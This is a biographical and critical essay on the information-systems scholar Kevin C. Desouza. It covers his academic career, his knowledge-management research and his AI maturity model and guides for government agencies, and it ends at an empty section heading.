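# Kevin C. Desouza: from knowledge management to the study of AI in government

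## Education and academic posts

Kevin C. Desouza studies information systems, or how organisations build, use and manage computing and data. He heads the Graduate School of Business at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in Brisbane, Australia, and is a nonresident senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, D.C. Readers of AI policy are most likely to know him for comparing the AI strategies of 34 governments with a doctoral student, work that QUT publicised in *Prof Desouza & PhD student published in Brookings*. Public managers may know him for the 2018 guide to adopting AI that he wrote for the IBM Center for The Business of Government, a research programme that IBM sponsors.

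His early research dealt with knowledge management, the practice and study of how organisations capture, share and use what their people know. Like information systems, it belongs more to management than to computer science. A researcher in either field might ask why staff ignore a new database, or who in an agency should decide which software to buy, but would mostly not study how the software itself works.

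Desouza's curriculum vitae of 12 January 2017, *Kevin C. Desouza* (Desouza, 2017), is the best guide to the first half of his career. It gives the start and end month of each American post. His main posts were as follows.

| Dates | University and school | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Dec 2005 – Sept 2010 | Washington, Information School | Assistant professor |
| Sept 2010 – Aug 2011 | Washington, Information School | Associate professor |
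| Aug 2011 – Aug 2012 | Virginia Tech, School of Public and International Affairs | Associate professor |
| Aug 2012 – Aug 2014 | Arizona State, School of Public Affairs | Associate professor |
| Aug 2014 – Aug 2015 | Arizona State, School of Public Affairs | Professor |
| From Aug 2015 | Arizona State, School of Public Affairs | Foundation Professor |
| From 2018, 2019 or the start of 2020 | QUT Business School | Professor |

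### Degrees in Chicago

Desouza earned three degrees from business schools in Chicago. He received a Bachelor of Science from the University of Illinois at Chicago (UIC) in 2000, with majors in accounting and in information and decision sciences, and an MBA from the Illinois Institute of Technology in 2001, with a concentration in information management. He then returned to UIC and completed a doctorate in management information systems in 2006. His degrees trained him in business and information management rather than in how to build AI, and his 2018 guide for the IBM Center also focuses on management, with advice on data, staff skills and risk.

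*Kevin C. DeSouza*, an early author note in Ivey Business Journal, calls Desouza a professor of information management at UIC and principal researcher at Paradigm Inc., a Chicago non-profit. However, his CV lists no UIC post, and his first professorship of any rank began in Seattle in December 2005. The professor title is probably a mistake for whatever position he held as a doctoral student.

According to *Dr. Kevin C. Desouza*, a note from the American Library Association's ALA Store, he also founded and ran the Engaged Enterprise, a consulting firm with its own small think tank. Its consultants worked on knowledge management, crisis management and information systems planning, and took on intelligence assignments about governments and business competitors. The note was written while he was at Washington and already describes the firm in the past tense.

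### The University of Washington, 2005–2011

Desouza moved from a business faculty to the University of Washington's Information School. Schools of this kind grew largely out of library science, and their staff study how people find and use information, so he could continue working on his subject there.

He also joined the affiliated faculty of the university's Center for American Politics and Public Policy in his first month. He received adjunct appointments in electrical engineering in October 2006 and at the Evans School of Public Policy and Governance in September 2009. In 2010 he and a co-author published work on a large computing project at the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency. His turn towards the public sector began in Seattle, several years before any school of public affairs employed him full time.

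In August 2006, eight months after he arrived, Desouza founded the Institute for National Security Education and Research, a university-wide initiative that he directed until February 2008. At a defence symposium in San Diego in June 2006, he discussed whether defence departments could make their hierarchies agile and resilient. At Tennessee State University in September 2007, he spoke about fragmented information in the intelligence agencies. Both lectures dealt with an old knowledge management problem in a new setting, where what one person in an organisation knows doesn't reach the person who needs it.

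Accounts differ on who founded the Institute for Innovation in Information Management (I3M), the other Washington institute Desouza ran. *Kevin Desouza named director of Virginia Tech's Metropolitan Institute* (Virginia Tech News, 2011) credits him with founding it. *Desouza named associate dean for research with ASU's College of Public Programs* (ASU News, 2012) calls him a co-founder, as does the summary at the head of his CV. The CV's list of dated posts describes him as a "founding faculty member" from December 2005 and as director from March 2007 until he left in August 2011. "Co-founder" is the safer description, because in December 2005 he was in his first month as an assistant professor and probably did not set up an institute alone.

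He spent a good part of 2008 abroad. He was at the London School of Economics from January to May, with a short stay at a business school in Montpellier in May, and then at the University of the Witwatersrand in South Africa from July to October. He went back to South Africa for the same months of 2009. In June of that year he began a visiting professorship at the University of Ljubljana in Slovenia, which he still held in 2017. (He has also held a visiting position at the Accenture Institute for High Business Performance in Massachusetts, which he does not date.)

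From 2006, before he held his Slovenian title, Desouza chaired the committee for Peter Baloh's dissertation in Ljubljana. Its topic, how to match knowledge management systems to what people in an organisation need to know, was close to Desouza's own doctoral field. From 2007 he co-chaired the committee for a Seattle dissertation on technology and the state, Volodymyr Lysenko's study of online political protest in authoritarian and semi-authoritarian countries. Desouza and Lysenko later published together on Moldova, Belarus and other former Soviet countries.

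Washington promoted Desouza to associate professor in September 2010. Brookings' *Kevin C. Desouza* lists Washington among his tenured posts, and American universities usually grant tenure with that promotion. He therefore probably held tenure there for only eleven months.

### Virginia Tech and Arizona State University

In August 2011 Virginia Tech made him director of its Metropolitan Institute, a research centre in the region around Washington, D.C. The institute supports research on how to design, plan and govern cities, and publishes the journal *Housing Policy Debate*. The job came with an associate professorship in the university's Center for Public Administration and Policy.

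The institute was part of a college of architecture and urban studies. Although Desouza's doctorate was in information systems, Jack Davis, the dean, welcomed him for his experience with large companies and government organisations on strategic management. Desouza stayed for one year.

Arizona State University (ASU) then recruited him as associate professor of public affairs and as the first associate dean for research in its College of Public Programs, from 16 August 2012. His job as associate dean was largely to connect researchers from different units, build joint projects and bring in more outside money. He told ASU News that he wanted to "serve as a catalyst". Jonathan Koppell, who led the college, described Desouza's core interest as "strategic management in the public interest", and gave information systems, intelligence operations and crisis management as examples. So two deans in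 two years, one in urban studies and one in public affairs, wanted him for much the same expertise.

He remained associate dean until May 2016, and during that time he became a full professor and then Foundation Professor, a senior title at ASU. His CV lists courses on public entrepreneurship and on leadership and change, along with a final-year project class, but none on information systems.

From March 2013 to June 2015 he was also interim director of Decision Theater, an ASU facility where officials and researchers gather in front of large screens to explore data and computer models of a policy problem, such as a city's water supply. He stayed on for another year as an adviser to the executive director. In November 2015 he gave a keynote lecture in Alaska, "Beyond Modeling and Visualization", on how to go from such displays to designing actual policies.

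Brookings appointed him a nonresident senior fellow in October 2014, while he held these posts. By then his research had also moved into public affairs. In the CV he selects fifteen journal articles, all from 2011 or later, to represent his work. Seven appeared in journals of public administration or urban studies and only three in information systems journals. He chose them while he was a professor of public affairs, so the selection may overstate the shift. But the articles are about the 2010 census, phone apps for residents, and the cities of Pune and Chennai, rather than knowledge management in firms.

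AI appears late in Desouza's CV, with a December 2016 keynote on algorithms in the public sphere at a workshop on AI and autonomous applications. He had published a book on AI and knowledge management in 2002, but he does not include it among the four books he lists.

### The move to QUT

Desouza already had Australian contacts when he left Arizona. He lectured at Deakin University and the University of Wollongong in 2015 and consulted for Deakin in 2016. The exact date of his move to QUT is unclear. He was still a Foundation Professor at ASU on 28 February 2018, when the IBM Center for The Business of Government, which published his AI guide, announced it in *How Can Agencies Effectively Implement Artificial Intelligence?* (2018). He had almost certainly moved by 2020, because QUT's archive of his publications, QUT ePrints' *Desouza, Kevin*, includes an article he wrote with colleagues on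 how smart Australian cities are, dated 5 February 2020, and a longer report on the same subject that QUT published that year.

Two further clues favour 2018. The IBM Center for The Business of Government created its web page *Kevin C. Desouza* (2018) on 9 April 2018, and the biography on it places him at QUT. Someone may have rewritten the biography since, as its count of ten books suggests, because most of his biographies list nine. Governing, an American magazine on state and local government, says in its contributor's note *Kevin C. Desouza* that his term on the board of the Alliance for Innovation, which he had joined in 2012, ended in 2018. That would fit a departure from the United States that year, but board terms end for many reasons.

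Undated biographies are little help here because universities and publishers copy them and don't update them. Salzburg Global's *Kevin Desouza* still places him in Arizona. QUT's current profile, *Professor Kevin Desouza*, credits him with more than 130 articles, although he had already counted more than 150 in January 2017.

Desouza probably took up a research fellowship at the China Institute for Urban Governance, part of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, in his last year or so at ASU. The fellowship appears in Salzburg Global's outdated biography of him but not in his CV of January 2017. A visiting appointment at Università Bocconi in Milan is also missing from the CV but appears in his QUT biographies, so it too probably dates from after January 2017.

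At QUT he became Professor of Business, Technology and Strategy in the School of Management. He was again in a business school, as he had been for his degrees, but he continued to work on the public sector. QUT lists policy and administration among his research fields, along with information systems and strategy. The doctoral theses he has helped to supervise there include two from 2022, on chatbots in public services and on what AI makes possible for the public sector, and two from 2026 on the responsible use of AI by local government. One of his current students is designing a knowledge management model that incorporates generative AI, which combines his earliest research subject with his most recent. He also does paid work outside the university. In *About Me*, the biography on his website, he mentions advising a management consulting firm on national AI strategies and a mining company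 on innovation.

QUT later made him head of its Graduate School of Business, which teaches the MBA and runs short courses for executives. QUT's staff pages do not give a start date, but successive versions place the appointment in the fifteen months or so after March 2025. In March 2025 or shortly after, QUT's *Graduate School of Business* still listed Sarah Kelly as head and Desouza as a professor in the School of Management. By June 2026, QUT's *Leadership and vision* listed him among the heads of school. Kelly had moved to another job by 11 August 2026, when QUT (2026) named her one of two leaders of a new leadership institute. Brookings and Desouza's own website still list only his professorship.

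As head of the school, he stays in contact with officials as well as executives. The school offers an MBA, a short course on AI for business value, and the Public Sector Management Program, a postgraduate course for government staff that began in 1991. QUT has taught the program to employees of the federal government and of every Australian state and territory since 2015.

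## Early books and case studies on knowledge management

Desouza published *Managing Knowledge With Artificial Intelligence* in July 2002, while he was a research associate at the University of Illinois at Chicago and four years before he finished his doctorate. The book is an introduction for business readers with no technical background. His work therefore involved AI from the start, as a tool to help companies use what they knew.

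According to the publisher's description, Desouza thought that managers and engineers gave each other too little attention. Managers doubted that AI would help them day to day, and engineers working on a faster algorithm seldom asked how a business would use it. He told managers that AI could make their companies much more productive, and predicted that firms would soon trade knowledge as they trade physical goods.

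In 2003 Desouza named expert systems and case-based reasoning as prominent AI techniques for sharing knowledge, and the book probably dealt with both. An expert system applies if-then rules that its builders have drawn from a specialist. For example, if a printer has power but does not respond, the user should check the cable. A case-based reasoning program stores past problems with their solutions, finds the one most like the new problem and adapts its solution. Both techniques require someone to put the knowledge into words first, and much of Desouza's research over the next few years was about why people don't do this.

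The publisher called the book among the first of its kind, although AI researchers had already met in Cambridge, England, in December 1999 for a workshop on the same subject. The workshop's report, *Using AI to Enable Knowledge Management* (2000), came from SGES, a British group of expert systems specialists, and included a bibliography on knowledge management.

### Why engineers avoided knowledge databases

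By 2003 many software companies had built databases where programmers could record bug fixes for colleagues to look up, but programmers were often reluctant to contribute. Desouza spoke to 50 engineers in ten organisations, from mid-sized firms to some of the largest American companies, and described three reasons for their reluctance in *Barriers to Effective Use of Knowledge Management Systems in Software Engineering*, published that January.

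The most serious problem, in his view, was that engineers were afraid of becoming known as experts. The databases kept statistics on who had read each entry and how useful they had found it, so anyone could work out who knew most about a subject. One engineer expected that if he posted tips on the Unix operating system, he would become the "Unix Guru" and never work on anything else. Software skills go out of date quickly, and engineers wanted projects that would teach them something new, so those with the most useful knowledge had a strong reason to keep it to themselves.

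Much of what engineers knew was also tacit knowledge, which people have not written down and often cannot fully state. Explicit knowledge is the kind that fits in a manual. A programmer at a Chicago consulting firm told Desouza that he had spent over an hour writing half a paragraph about one problem. He then filed it under "miscellaneous", because it was neither a bug report nor a new development.

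Finally, engineers had a better alternative, which was to call a colleague over, show them the bug and watch them fix it. Desouza called this way of passing on tacit knowledge "socialization", a term he took from Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi, who studied Japanese companies.

Desouza advised companies to reward people for contributing and to build systems that put engineers in touch with one another. He also wanted managers to assign people to projects for what they could learn rather than for what they already knew. That would remove the fear of becoming the Unix guru. He does not discuss the drawback that a client with a Unix problem usually wants the person who knows Unix.

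The article is a three-page opinion piece. Desouza says that in all ten organisations he found engineers who feared being known as experts, so the fear is unlikely to be peculiar to one firm. But he does not say how many engineers raised each concern, so readers cannot check his ranking or tell how often the fear stopped someone from contributing.

### The game-room study

In *Strategic contributions of game rooms to knowledge management* (2003), published in *Information & Management*, Desouza studied a company that had given its engineers somewhere to talk to each other. Such a space might help a company if engineers learn best through conversation with each other. He also wrote a shorter version for practitioners in June 2003.

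The company, which Desouza calls Beta Corporation, was a Chicago firm that sold IT systems to particular industries. Late in 1998, when programmers could easily find other jobs, its staff turnover rose above 10 per cent. Among other measures to keep people, the company opened two game rooms in its Chicago office, with arcade machines, a pool table, a dartboard, couches and free drinks. Desouza became involved after the company had decided to build them. He interviewed executives, the team that set up the rooms and randomly selected employees, and finally surveyed how staff used the rooms.

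Hardly anyone used the rooms at first. No executive visited in the first two weeks, and the company had said little about what the rooms were for. Employees told Desouza they were afraid to use them. One did not want anyone to catch him playing darts when he had three deadlines to meet, and another wondered whether managers kept track of who went in.

The executives then put sign-up sheets outside their doors so that any employee could book a game of pool with them. Department heads and project managers did the same for their teams. The company also set up an online board for anonymous questions and held meetings to explain the purpose of the rooms. Use of the rooms doubled after these changes.

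Once people were using the rooms regularly, the company added a database where staff could book games and post whatever they liked. Early posts were mostly tips on the games and suggestions for the rooms. Over time staff posted much more about their projects, including product ideas, defects and new ways of programming.

Desouza wanted to know how much of this was tacit knowledge, which is hard to measure because anything in a database is by definition explicit. He had several people read the posts and separate those that pointed to a manual or website from those in which someone had put their own experience or judgement into words. By this count, the tacit knowledge that staff exchanged rose by 32 per cent in 20 weeks.

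The company had tried boards for technical questions before, but few people had replied. Its chief information officer thought this was partly because engineers would rather demonstrate something than explain it. Desouza attributes the later success to the games, which made sharing enjoyable, and to the game room, where anyone who wanted to know more could meet the author of a post.

This is plausible, but the 32 per cent figure does not show that the game rooms caused the increase. Executives joined in, managers explained the rooms and the company opened the database, all within a fairly short time. Desouza also had no similar firm without game rooms for comparison, and posts to a new database may well increase anyway as people get used to it. The figure also leaves out the conversations at the pool table, which interested him most. In January he had warned that the number of posts may be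 a poor guide to how much people share. His subtitle calls the results preliminary, which seems right.

A stronger study would measure the effect on the work. Teasley and colleagues (2000) did this for six software teams that companies had moved into shared project rooms, and found that their productivity doubled. Team members could easily reach each other, and everyone could see the plans and drawings on the walls. This supports Desouza's view that being close together helps engineers learn from each other, but it doesn't show whether pool tables help, because these teams used their rooms for work.

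Getting to know people may matter more than the game itself. Christian (2003), in *“Facilitating Tacit Knowledge Exchange” but nothing beats personal contact*, compared the game-room article with his own experience of an investment bank's internal chat system. Colleagues gave him much better answers once he had spent some time with them in person or on the phone. This is only one person's experience, but he describes the same effect among colleagues who exchanged knowledge by chat.

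Desouza later worked with Y.A. Lin on a computer simulation of how knowledge passes between individuals, which Desouza's CV lists as a 2010 conference paper. Simulation makes it easier to separate possible causes because the researcher can change one factor and hold the rest constant, but the results depend on how accurate the assumptions about people's behavior are.

### Small firms

Beta was large enough to have departments and a CIO. Desouza also spent nine months with Yukika Awazu, a colleague at his consulting firm's think tank, studying how 25 small and medium-sized companies managed knowledge. In *Knowledge management at SMEs* (2006), they concluded that small firms have little money and few staff, so they find their own ways to manage knowledge rather than doing what large companies do on a smaller scale. They use this knowledge to make up for what they lack.

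The article describes five peculiarities of small firms. Later work, such as *Absorptive capacity and knowledge management in small and medium enterprises*, cites it on the importance of using knowledge from outside the company. A year earlier, in *Managing knowledge in SMEs* (2005), Desouza and Awazu had listed seven peculiarities from the same nine months of research. The number therefore depends on how they grouped their findings, and the general conclusion deserves more weight than the list.

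Desouza and Awazu hoped others would follow up with more detailed research. Wee and Chua (2013) did so in *The peculiarities of knowledge management processes in SMEs*, with 21 interviews at four firms in Singapore. They found that the owner usually came up with new strategies and products. At a training company, staff called the chief executive the "product evangelist and chief architect". Employees worked close together and had so much knowledge in common that they could often reuse it without writing it down.

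This fits the earlier study and suggests why a small firm might not copy a large one. One of the Singapore firms had an office of 15 people, where nobody would need a database to find out who knows Unix. But such a firm also depends heavily on its owner, and may struggle if the owner runs out of ideas or leaves.

Neither study can settle whether Desouza and Awazu were right to believe that managing knowledge well makes small firms succeed. Wee and Chua chose only companies that had been in business for at least ten years. Firms that failed may have had equally inventive owners and close-knit staff, so a researcher would have to compare them with the survivors.

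### The textbook and its reviewers

Desouza had worked on knowledge management projects for about a decade when he and Scott Paquette published their textbook, *Knowledge Management* (2011). They wrote it for students in any field and drew on their consulting and research. Its chapter on the concept of knowledge, with Peter Baloh as lead author, places data, information, knowledge and wisdom along a continuum.

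Suppose a company's computer records the number 212 at nine o'clock on a Monday. That is data, which *The Nature of Knowledge* (Becerra-Fernandez and Wu, 2008) defines in the usual way as facts, observations or perceptions. If a report explains that 212 people failed to log in, against about ten on a normal Monday, the manager has information. An experienced administrator remembers that everyone had to choose a new password on Friday, guesses that they have forgotten it, and knows how to check that nobody is trying to break in. The administrator has knowledge, much of it probably tacit.

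The distinction matters when a company decides what to buy. According to HRM Guide's *Data, Information and Knowledge*, Thomas Davenport and Laurence Prusak, who wrote a well-known book on the subject, believed that many organisations had confused the three and spent large sums on technology with no useful result. In the example, a better database would give the manager a clearer report but not the administrator's judgement.

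Desouza and Paquette therefore give technology an "essential, albeit supporting, role". They cover machine learning as a way to discover knowledge in databases, and the chapter on applying knowledge compares the strengths and weaknesses of people and machines. But AI is one of many methods in the book, whereas Desouza had built his 2002 book around it.

Independent reviewers mostly liked the textbook. Parry (2012), in a review of *Knowledge Management*, found the chapter on the concept of knowledge very effective and recommended the book to students, but complained of business jargon and wanted more case studies in the theoretical chapters. Bawden (2012), in *Fads, assimilations and knowledge management*, called it one of the better books of its kind. He also noticed that the book describes the knowledge management fad as having receded, then says two pages later that it has not faded. He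 took this to mean that the hype had gone but the substance remained.

Tom Wilson, an information scientist, charged that knowledge management was a fad. He argued in 2002 that its practitioners were really managing information, or organising work so that people could cooperate. Bawden thought the field had since largely come to describe itself in these terms.

Desouza's studies fit Wilson's description fairly well. Beta's database held information, and its executives changed how people worked together when they played pool with their staff. But his description is mainly an objection to the name "knowledge management". Engineers who avoid a database for fear of being typecast are a problem for their company, whatever the field is called.

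### Employees' ideas

In *Intrapreneurship* (2011), Desouza turned from employees' knowledge to their ideas. An intrapreneur develops a new product or way of working inside an existing organisation rather than by starting a company. Desouza argues that organisations waste many of their employees' best ideas, even though employees often suspect these ideas are valuable and managers know the company needs them to compete. He argues that organisations need a deliberate process for handling ideas.

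Desouza follows an idea from the employee who thinks of it to the people who use it. The employee has to find support, and managers have to choose which ideas to pursue. The organisation then tests an idea by experiment before selling the result to customers or spreading it among its staff. He gives advice to both employees and managers. The book covers small improvements to internal processes as well as radically new products.

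The book draws on his research and on his consulting for thirty global organisations. Consulting lets a researcher see how companies treat ideas in practice, including internal disagreements that they don't publish. But companies that hire a consultant on innovation have probably already decided that they have a problem, so these thirty cannot show how often companies in general waste good ideas. They also cannot show how much more a company would earn by following his advice.

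Julian Birkinshaw, a professor at London Business School, wrote in an endorsement on Desouza's website that most companies kill off new ideas through standard procedures and aversion to risk, and that the book provides the solution. The endorsement is useful evidence of what Desouza argues, but weaker evidence that his advice works, because endorsements help to sell books.

Desouza soon made the same argument to governments. In 2014 he and K.L. Smith wrote about intrapreneurship for *Government Technology*, an American magazine, and he lectured in Chile on managing ideas in the public sector.

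## Interviews with officials and maturity models for government AI

Desouza came to government AI through writing guides for public managers. The IBM Center's biography of him lists seven reports he wrote for the Center, alone or with others. One, from February 2014, was about big data, meaning data sets too large or varied for an organisation's usual tools, and the methods for using them. Three later ones, from 2018, 2021 and 2023, were about AI.

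### What 28 chief information officers said about big data

For *Realizing the Promise of Big Data* (2014), Desouza interviewed 28 chief information officers, the executives responsible for an organisation's computing and data. Six worked for the federal government, six for states and 16 for cities or counties. He left out agencies famous for big data, such as the National Security Agency, because their experience might not apply to an ordinary agency.

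Most of the CIOs had barely started with big data. None had begun working with unstructured data, such as social media posts, and most admitted that their data sets were not really big. One guessed that the agency analysed about 30 per cent of the data it stored. Another had nobody on staff who could run a simple regression, a basic statistical method for relating one quantity to others. Many avoided saying "big data" at work because the term had a bad reputation there, which one CIO blamed partly on the NSA's surveillance programme.

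The CIOs' main obstacle was poor data governance (the rules for how an organisation records, checks, shares and protects its data). In one large city, police officers typed descriptions of suspects into a free text box and had several dozen ways to enter someone's eye or hair colour. The CIO replaced the box with drop-down lists, which let the police process suspects faster. The change cost little, and 80 per cent of the CIOs expected to manage without significant new hardware or software for the first few years.

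The CIOs did not want their own departments to run big data projects. IT staff could install the tools, but other departments knew which questions were worth asking, and only senior managers could make those departments cooperate.

Desouza drew 17 steps from the interviews. Before a project starts, the CIO should find a senior sponsor, choose an easy but visible problem, and measure how well the current process works so that any improvement will show. The CIO should also decide in advance what would justify ending the project, because organisations tend to keep funding a failing project that has already cost a lot. Afterwards the team should discuss what went wrong without blaming anyone.

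Some of this continues Desouza's work on knowledge management. When he discusses reviews at the end of a project, he cites a 2005 article he wrote with Torgeir Dingsøyr and Yukika Awazu. One CIO complained that articles on big data never discussed failures and that only peers gave an honest account. The software engineers Desouza spoke to for his 2003 article had also preferred asking a colleague over searching a database.

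Desouza checked his findings more carefully than in his early company studies. He compiled them after 22 interviews, the last six of which added nothing new. Six other CIOs then read the report and recognised their own experience in it. The report is therefore probably a fair account of what CIOs thought at the time, but it doesn't show that the 17 steps work, because Desouza took them from what CIOs considered important and did not compare projects that followed them with projects that didn't.

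He also found that CIOs with strong professional networks were further along, though he warned that his sample was limited. Cause and effect could run either way, because he counted speaking at conferences as a sign of a strong network, and organisers tend to invite people whose projects have gone well.

### The 2018 guide to AI

Four years later, Desouza gave similar advice about AI in *Delivering Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2018). His advice covered machine learning, in which programs find patterns in data, and cognitive computing. The latter term was common in the 2010s, notably at IBM, for AI systems that process language and support decisions.

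The IBM Center for The Business of Government divides Desouza's advice into three areas. On technology and data, he told agencies to upgrade their computing, use cloud services and look for data-heavy tasks. On the workforce, he told them to train staff and redesign jobs around the new systems. On risk management, he told them to use AI to support human decisions and to make the systems secure, transparent and open to audit.

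Data governance and staff skills were already the CIOs' main worries in 2014. The advice on human decisions was newer, because AI systems, unlike drop-down lists, can recommend whom to investigate or whose application to refuse.

The guide also contained Desouza's first maturity model for AI. A maturity model is a series of stages that an organisation uses to rate its ability to do something. Philip Crosby published an early example in 1979, which rated how well companies managed quality on five levels, from "uncertainty" to "certainty".

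### How the 2021 maturity model works

Desouza revised the model over the next three years as he studied chatbots, machine learning and office automation in public agencies. The new version, in *Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2021), has six elements, three technical and three organisational.

The technical elements are big data, AI systems and analytical capacity. An agency needs data that it can find, trust and combine, and systems that can process it. Analytical capacity refers to people, including data scientists, lawyers, service designers and staff who can use the results.

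The organisational elements are innovation climate, governance and ethical frameworks, and strategic visioning. An agency with a good innovation climate lets staff experiment and accepts that some experiments will fail. Governance and ethical frameworks specify who is accountable for a system, how the agency guards against bias, and what happens when the system harms someone. Strategic visioning means senior leaders include AI in their long-term plans and fund it beyond the next election.

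An agency rates itself on each element at one of five levels. Shortened criteria for two of the elements follow.

| Level | Big data | Governance and ethical frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ad hoc | Very few data sets, of unknown quality | No rules for AI and nobody accountable |
| 2. Experimentation | Limited data, with improvised checks for each experiment | Preliminary ethical rules for pilot projects |
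| 3. Planning and deployment | Larger data sets that combine the agency's own systems | Formal rules that staff follow unevenly |
| 4. Scaling and learning | Data from outside the agency too, with defined quality checks | Mandatory rules, with departments accountable |
| 5. Enterprise-wide transformation | Linked data from many sources, with consistent standards | One department coordinates AI across the agency and updates the rules |

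An agency's overall level is its lowest level on any element. For example, a housing agency with excellent data might score 4 on big data and 3 on AI systems, analytical capacity, innovation climate and strategic visioning. If it has no rules on what AI may decide or who is responsible for mistakes, it scores 1 on governance. Its overall level is then 1 (ad hoc), even though its average is about 2.8.

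If the agency spends another year improving its data and raises that element to 5, its overall level is still 1. If it instead sets up a task force, writes basic ethical rules for its pilot projects and makes the project teams accountable, governance rises to 2 and so does the overall level. Under this rule, an agency that wants to raise its overall level has to put money into its weakest element, even when staff would rather work on what they already do well.

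Desouza describes two failures to explain why he chose this rule. One public agency put a lot of time and money into a data science unit, which built two AI tools. The agency had no overall ethical framework for using data, so it never deployed either tool. In the other case, a city manager planned to try robotic process automation, software that does repetitive office tasks such as sorting forms. The city had not prepared its staff to take part in developing the software. Employees feared that it would replace them, morale fell, and the city abandoned the project.

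In both cases, neglecting one element was enough to stop a project. But Desouza names neither organisation, gives no costs, and doesn't say whether other agencies with the same gaps succeeded. Two cases are weak evidence for his claim that an agency that invests in AI without fixing such gaps is "almost certain" to get poor results.

Desouza has better evidence for starting small. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which classifies reports of workplace injuries, began using AI in 2014 for the easiest part, coding the worker's occupation. AI assigned 5 per cent of all codes that year and nearly half by 2016, when it was more accurate than the human coders. But Desouza does not rate the Bureau on his six elements, so its success doesn't test the maturity model.

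### Has anyone tested the model?

Desouza showed the revised model to experienced public-sector professionals and changed it in response. He then sent it to a final group of executives, academics and consultants. Such readers can tell him whether the levels are clear and whether anything important is missing, but not whether agencies at level 4 get better results than agencies at level 2.

To find that out, researchers would have to rate many agencies and then follow their projects for several years. They could also check whether the lowest score predicts failure better than the average does. Neither Desouza nor Keegan (2024) reports such a test. Keegan's *Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector*, an excerpt that the IBM Center published three years later, uses the same elements and levels.

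The nearest evidence comes from a trial of a different model, developed by Dreyling and colleagues, which has eight dimensions and five levels. Lemmik (2024) tested it in a master's thesis at Tallinn University of Technology, *Operationalising an Artificial Intelligence Maturity Model in the Public Sector*. Five employees of Statistics Estonia, the national statistics office, rated their organisation at 1.75 on average. Four of them then assessed the exercise, giving it 2.5 out of 5 for usefulness in finding strengths and weaknesses. They had trouble choosing between the long descriptions of the levels.

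These results come from a handful of people, and Lemmik skipped the final report and group discussion that might have made the exercise more useful. But Desouza's model also has long descriptions, and its levels can be hard to tell apart. For instance, he discusses a trial of self-driving trolleys in Bryan, Texas, under the planning and deployment level but calls it typical of experimentation.

Lemmik also notes that researchers have rarely validated maturity models of any kind. For now, Desouza's model is best used as a checklist, because it can help an agency find gaps, such as having no rules for AI, whether or not the overall score predicts anything.

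### Public trust

An agency can score well on all six elements and still find that residents don't want its AI. Desouza and Gregory Dawson, a professor at Arizona State University and former government consultant at PricewaterhouseCoopers, addressed this problem in *Pathways to Trusted Progress with Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They drew on their own research and on a workshop that the IBM Center held with senior Australian officials in Canberra in May 2023.

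They divide trust in both the government and its AI into belief in their ability, integrity and benevolence. A resident might believe that a benefits system calculates correctly but suspect that the government built it to cut payments, a suspicion that better software would not remove.

Their examples show how such systems can lose public trust. From 2017, Rotterdam used machine learning to choose which welfare recipients to investigate, and the system gave women and younger people higher risk scores. Britain's system for Universal Credit, a welfare benefit, underpaid people who received wages several times a month.

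Whether people accept AI also depends on what it does. Desouza and Dawson cite a 2022 study by Gesk and Leyer, who found people highly unwilling to let a fully autonomous system handle a service for one person, such as a camping permit, but highly willing if AI only advised an official. For services that affect everyone, such as a broad health programme, people were somewhat willing to accept even full autonomy.

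Desouza and Dawson recommend keeping people involved, and involving more of them when in doubt. They also want governments to justify each system to the public and explain how it reaches its results. Residents should be able to question a system's data before launch and appeal its decisions afterwards. A public database should record errors, and regular audits should check that the system stays consistent. Amsterdam and Helsinki did part of this in 2020, when they published registers of their algorithms with a contact person for each.

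These are sensible ways to make officials answerable, but Desouza and Dawson don't show that they increase trust. The workshop participants were officials, who can only guess what would reassure the public. Keeping a person involved may also make a system more acceptable without making its decisions better. Desouza had noted in 2021 that there was little solid research on how algorithms influence the people meant to check them.

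### IBM's interest in the advice

IBM, which sells AI and consulting to governments, owns the Center that published all these reports. According to Keegan, the Center commissioned the 2018 guide. Executives from IBM's commercial business co-signed the forewords of the 2014, 2021 and 2023 reports, and the last two each end with a short description of IBM's consulting services.

Some of the advice suits IBM. In 2021 Desouza criticised agencies for building their own AI when they could rent it, and his success stories included a city app in Surrey, British Columbia, that used IBM's Watson. The maturity model also favours adoption, because its higher levels require AI projects. An agency that studies AI carefully and decides against it would stay near the lowest level.

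The Center's stated purpose, to stimulate research and discussion on how to make government more effective, does not answer the concern. A better defence is that Desouza also gave advice that could reduce IBM's sales. In 2014 he reported that most CIOs needed no major purchases, and told them to concentrate on their data when sales consultants called. In 2021 he warned agencies not to depend wholly on outside vendors, and suggested universities and start-ups as alternatives to large consulting firms. IBM's ownership is a good reason to check his advice on buying AI against independent sources, but it matters little for his advice to clean up data or let people appeal.

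### Generative AI and agents

Desouza designed the model before agencies could easily buy generative AI, which writes text and computer code on request. He and Dawson mention generative AI only briefly in 2023, and the 2024 excerpt does not mention it. In 2025 and 2026, agencies also had to consider AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, such as reading an application, looking up records and writing to the applicant.

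Much of the older advice still applies. An agency needs to measure its current service before changing it and to name someone accountable for errors. Renting AI makes more sense than before, since few agencies could train a leading model themselves, but the warning about depending on a vendor is also more relevant. Desouza's description of the lowest maturity level, where individuals use AI "in the shadows", also fits employees who paste official documents into a chatbot without telling anyone.

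The advice on data is more dated. Desouza called data the most vital resource for building AI, but a general-purpose model has already learned from other people's data how to write and summarise. An agency with few good data sets of its own could safely use one to draft routine letters, yet the agency would still rate as ad hoc under the weakest-element rule. Good records matter more when the system has to answer questions about a particular person's case.

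Explainability is harder to apply. Desouza and Dawson say that an agency should be able to specify the data used to train a system, and should reconsider or cancel the system if it can't. Taken literally, this would rule out many commercial language models, because their suppliers don't publish their full training data. A more practical standard would be to test the model on the agency's own cases, repeat the tests whenever the supplier changes the model, and record what information the model used in each case.

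Agents also blur the report's distinction between AI that advises and AI that acts. An agent might suggest a permit decision, wait for an official to approve it, then update the records and email the applicant on its own. An agency would therefore have to decide which actions need a person's approval, instead of choosing one level of autonomy for the whole system.

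## Comparing national AI strategies and studying local government

Desouza wrote his IBM guides for people running a single agency. At Brookings he has mostly asked larger questions, such as how AI will affect city budgets and how countries' AI plans differ. Since October 2014 he has been a nonresident senior fellow there, writing for the think tank while employed by a university. He is part of the Center for Technology Innovation, which belongs to the Governance Studies programme. By January 2017 he had also put together "Ideas to Retire", a Brookings series on practices that hold back new technology in government.

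### Local government in 2035

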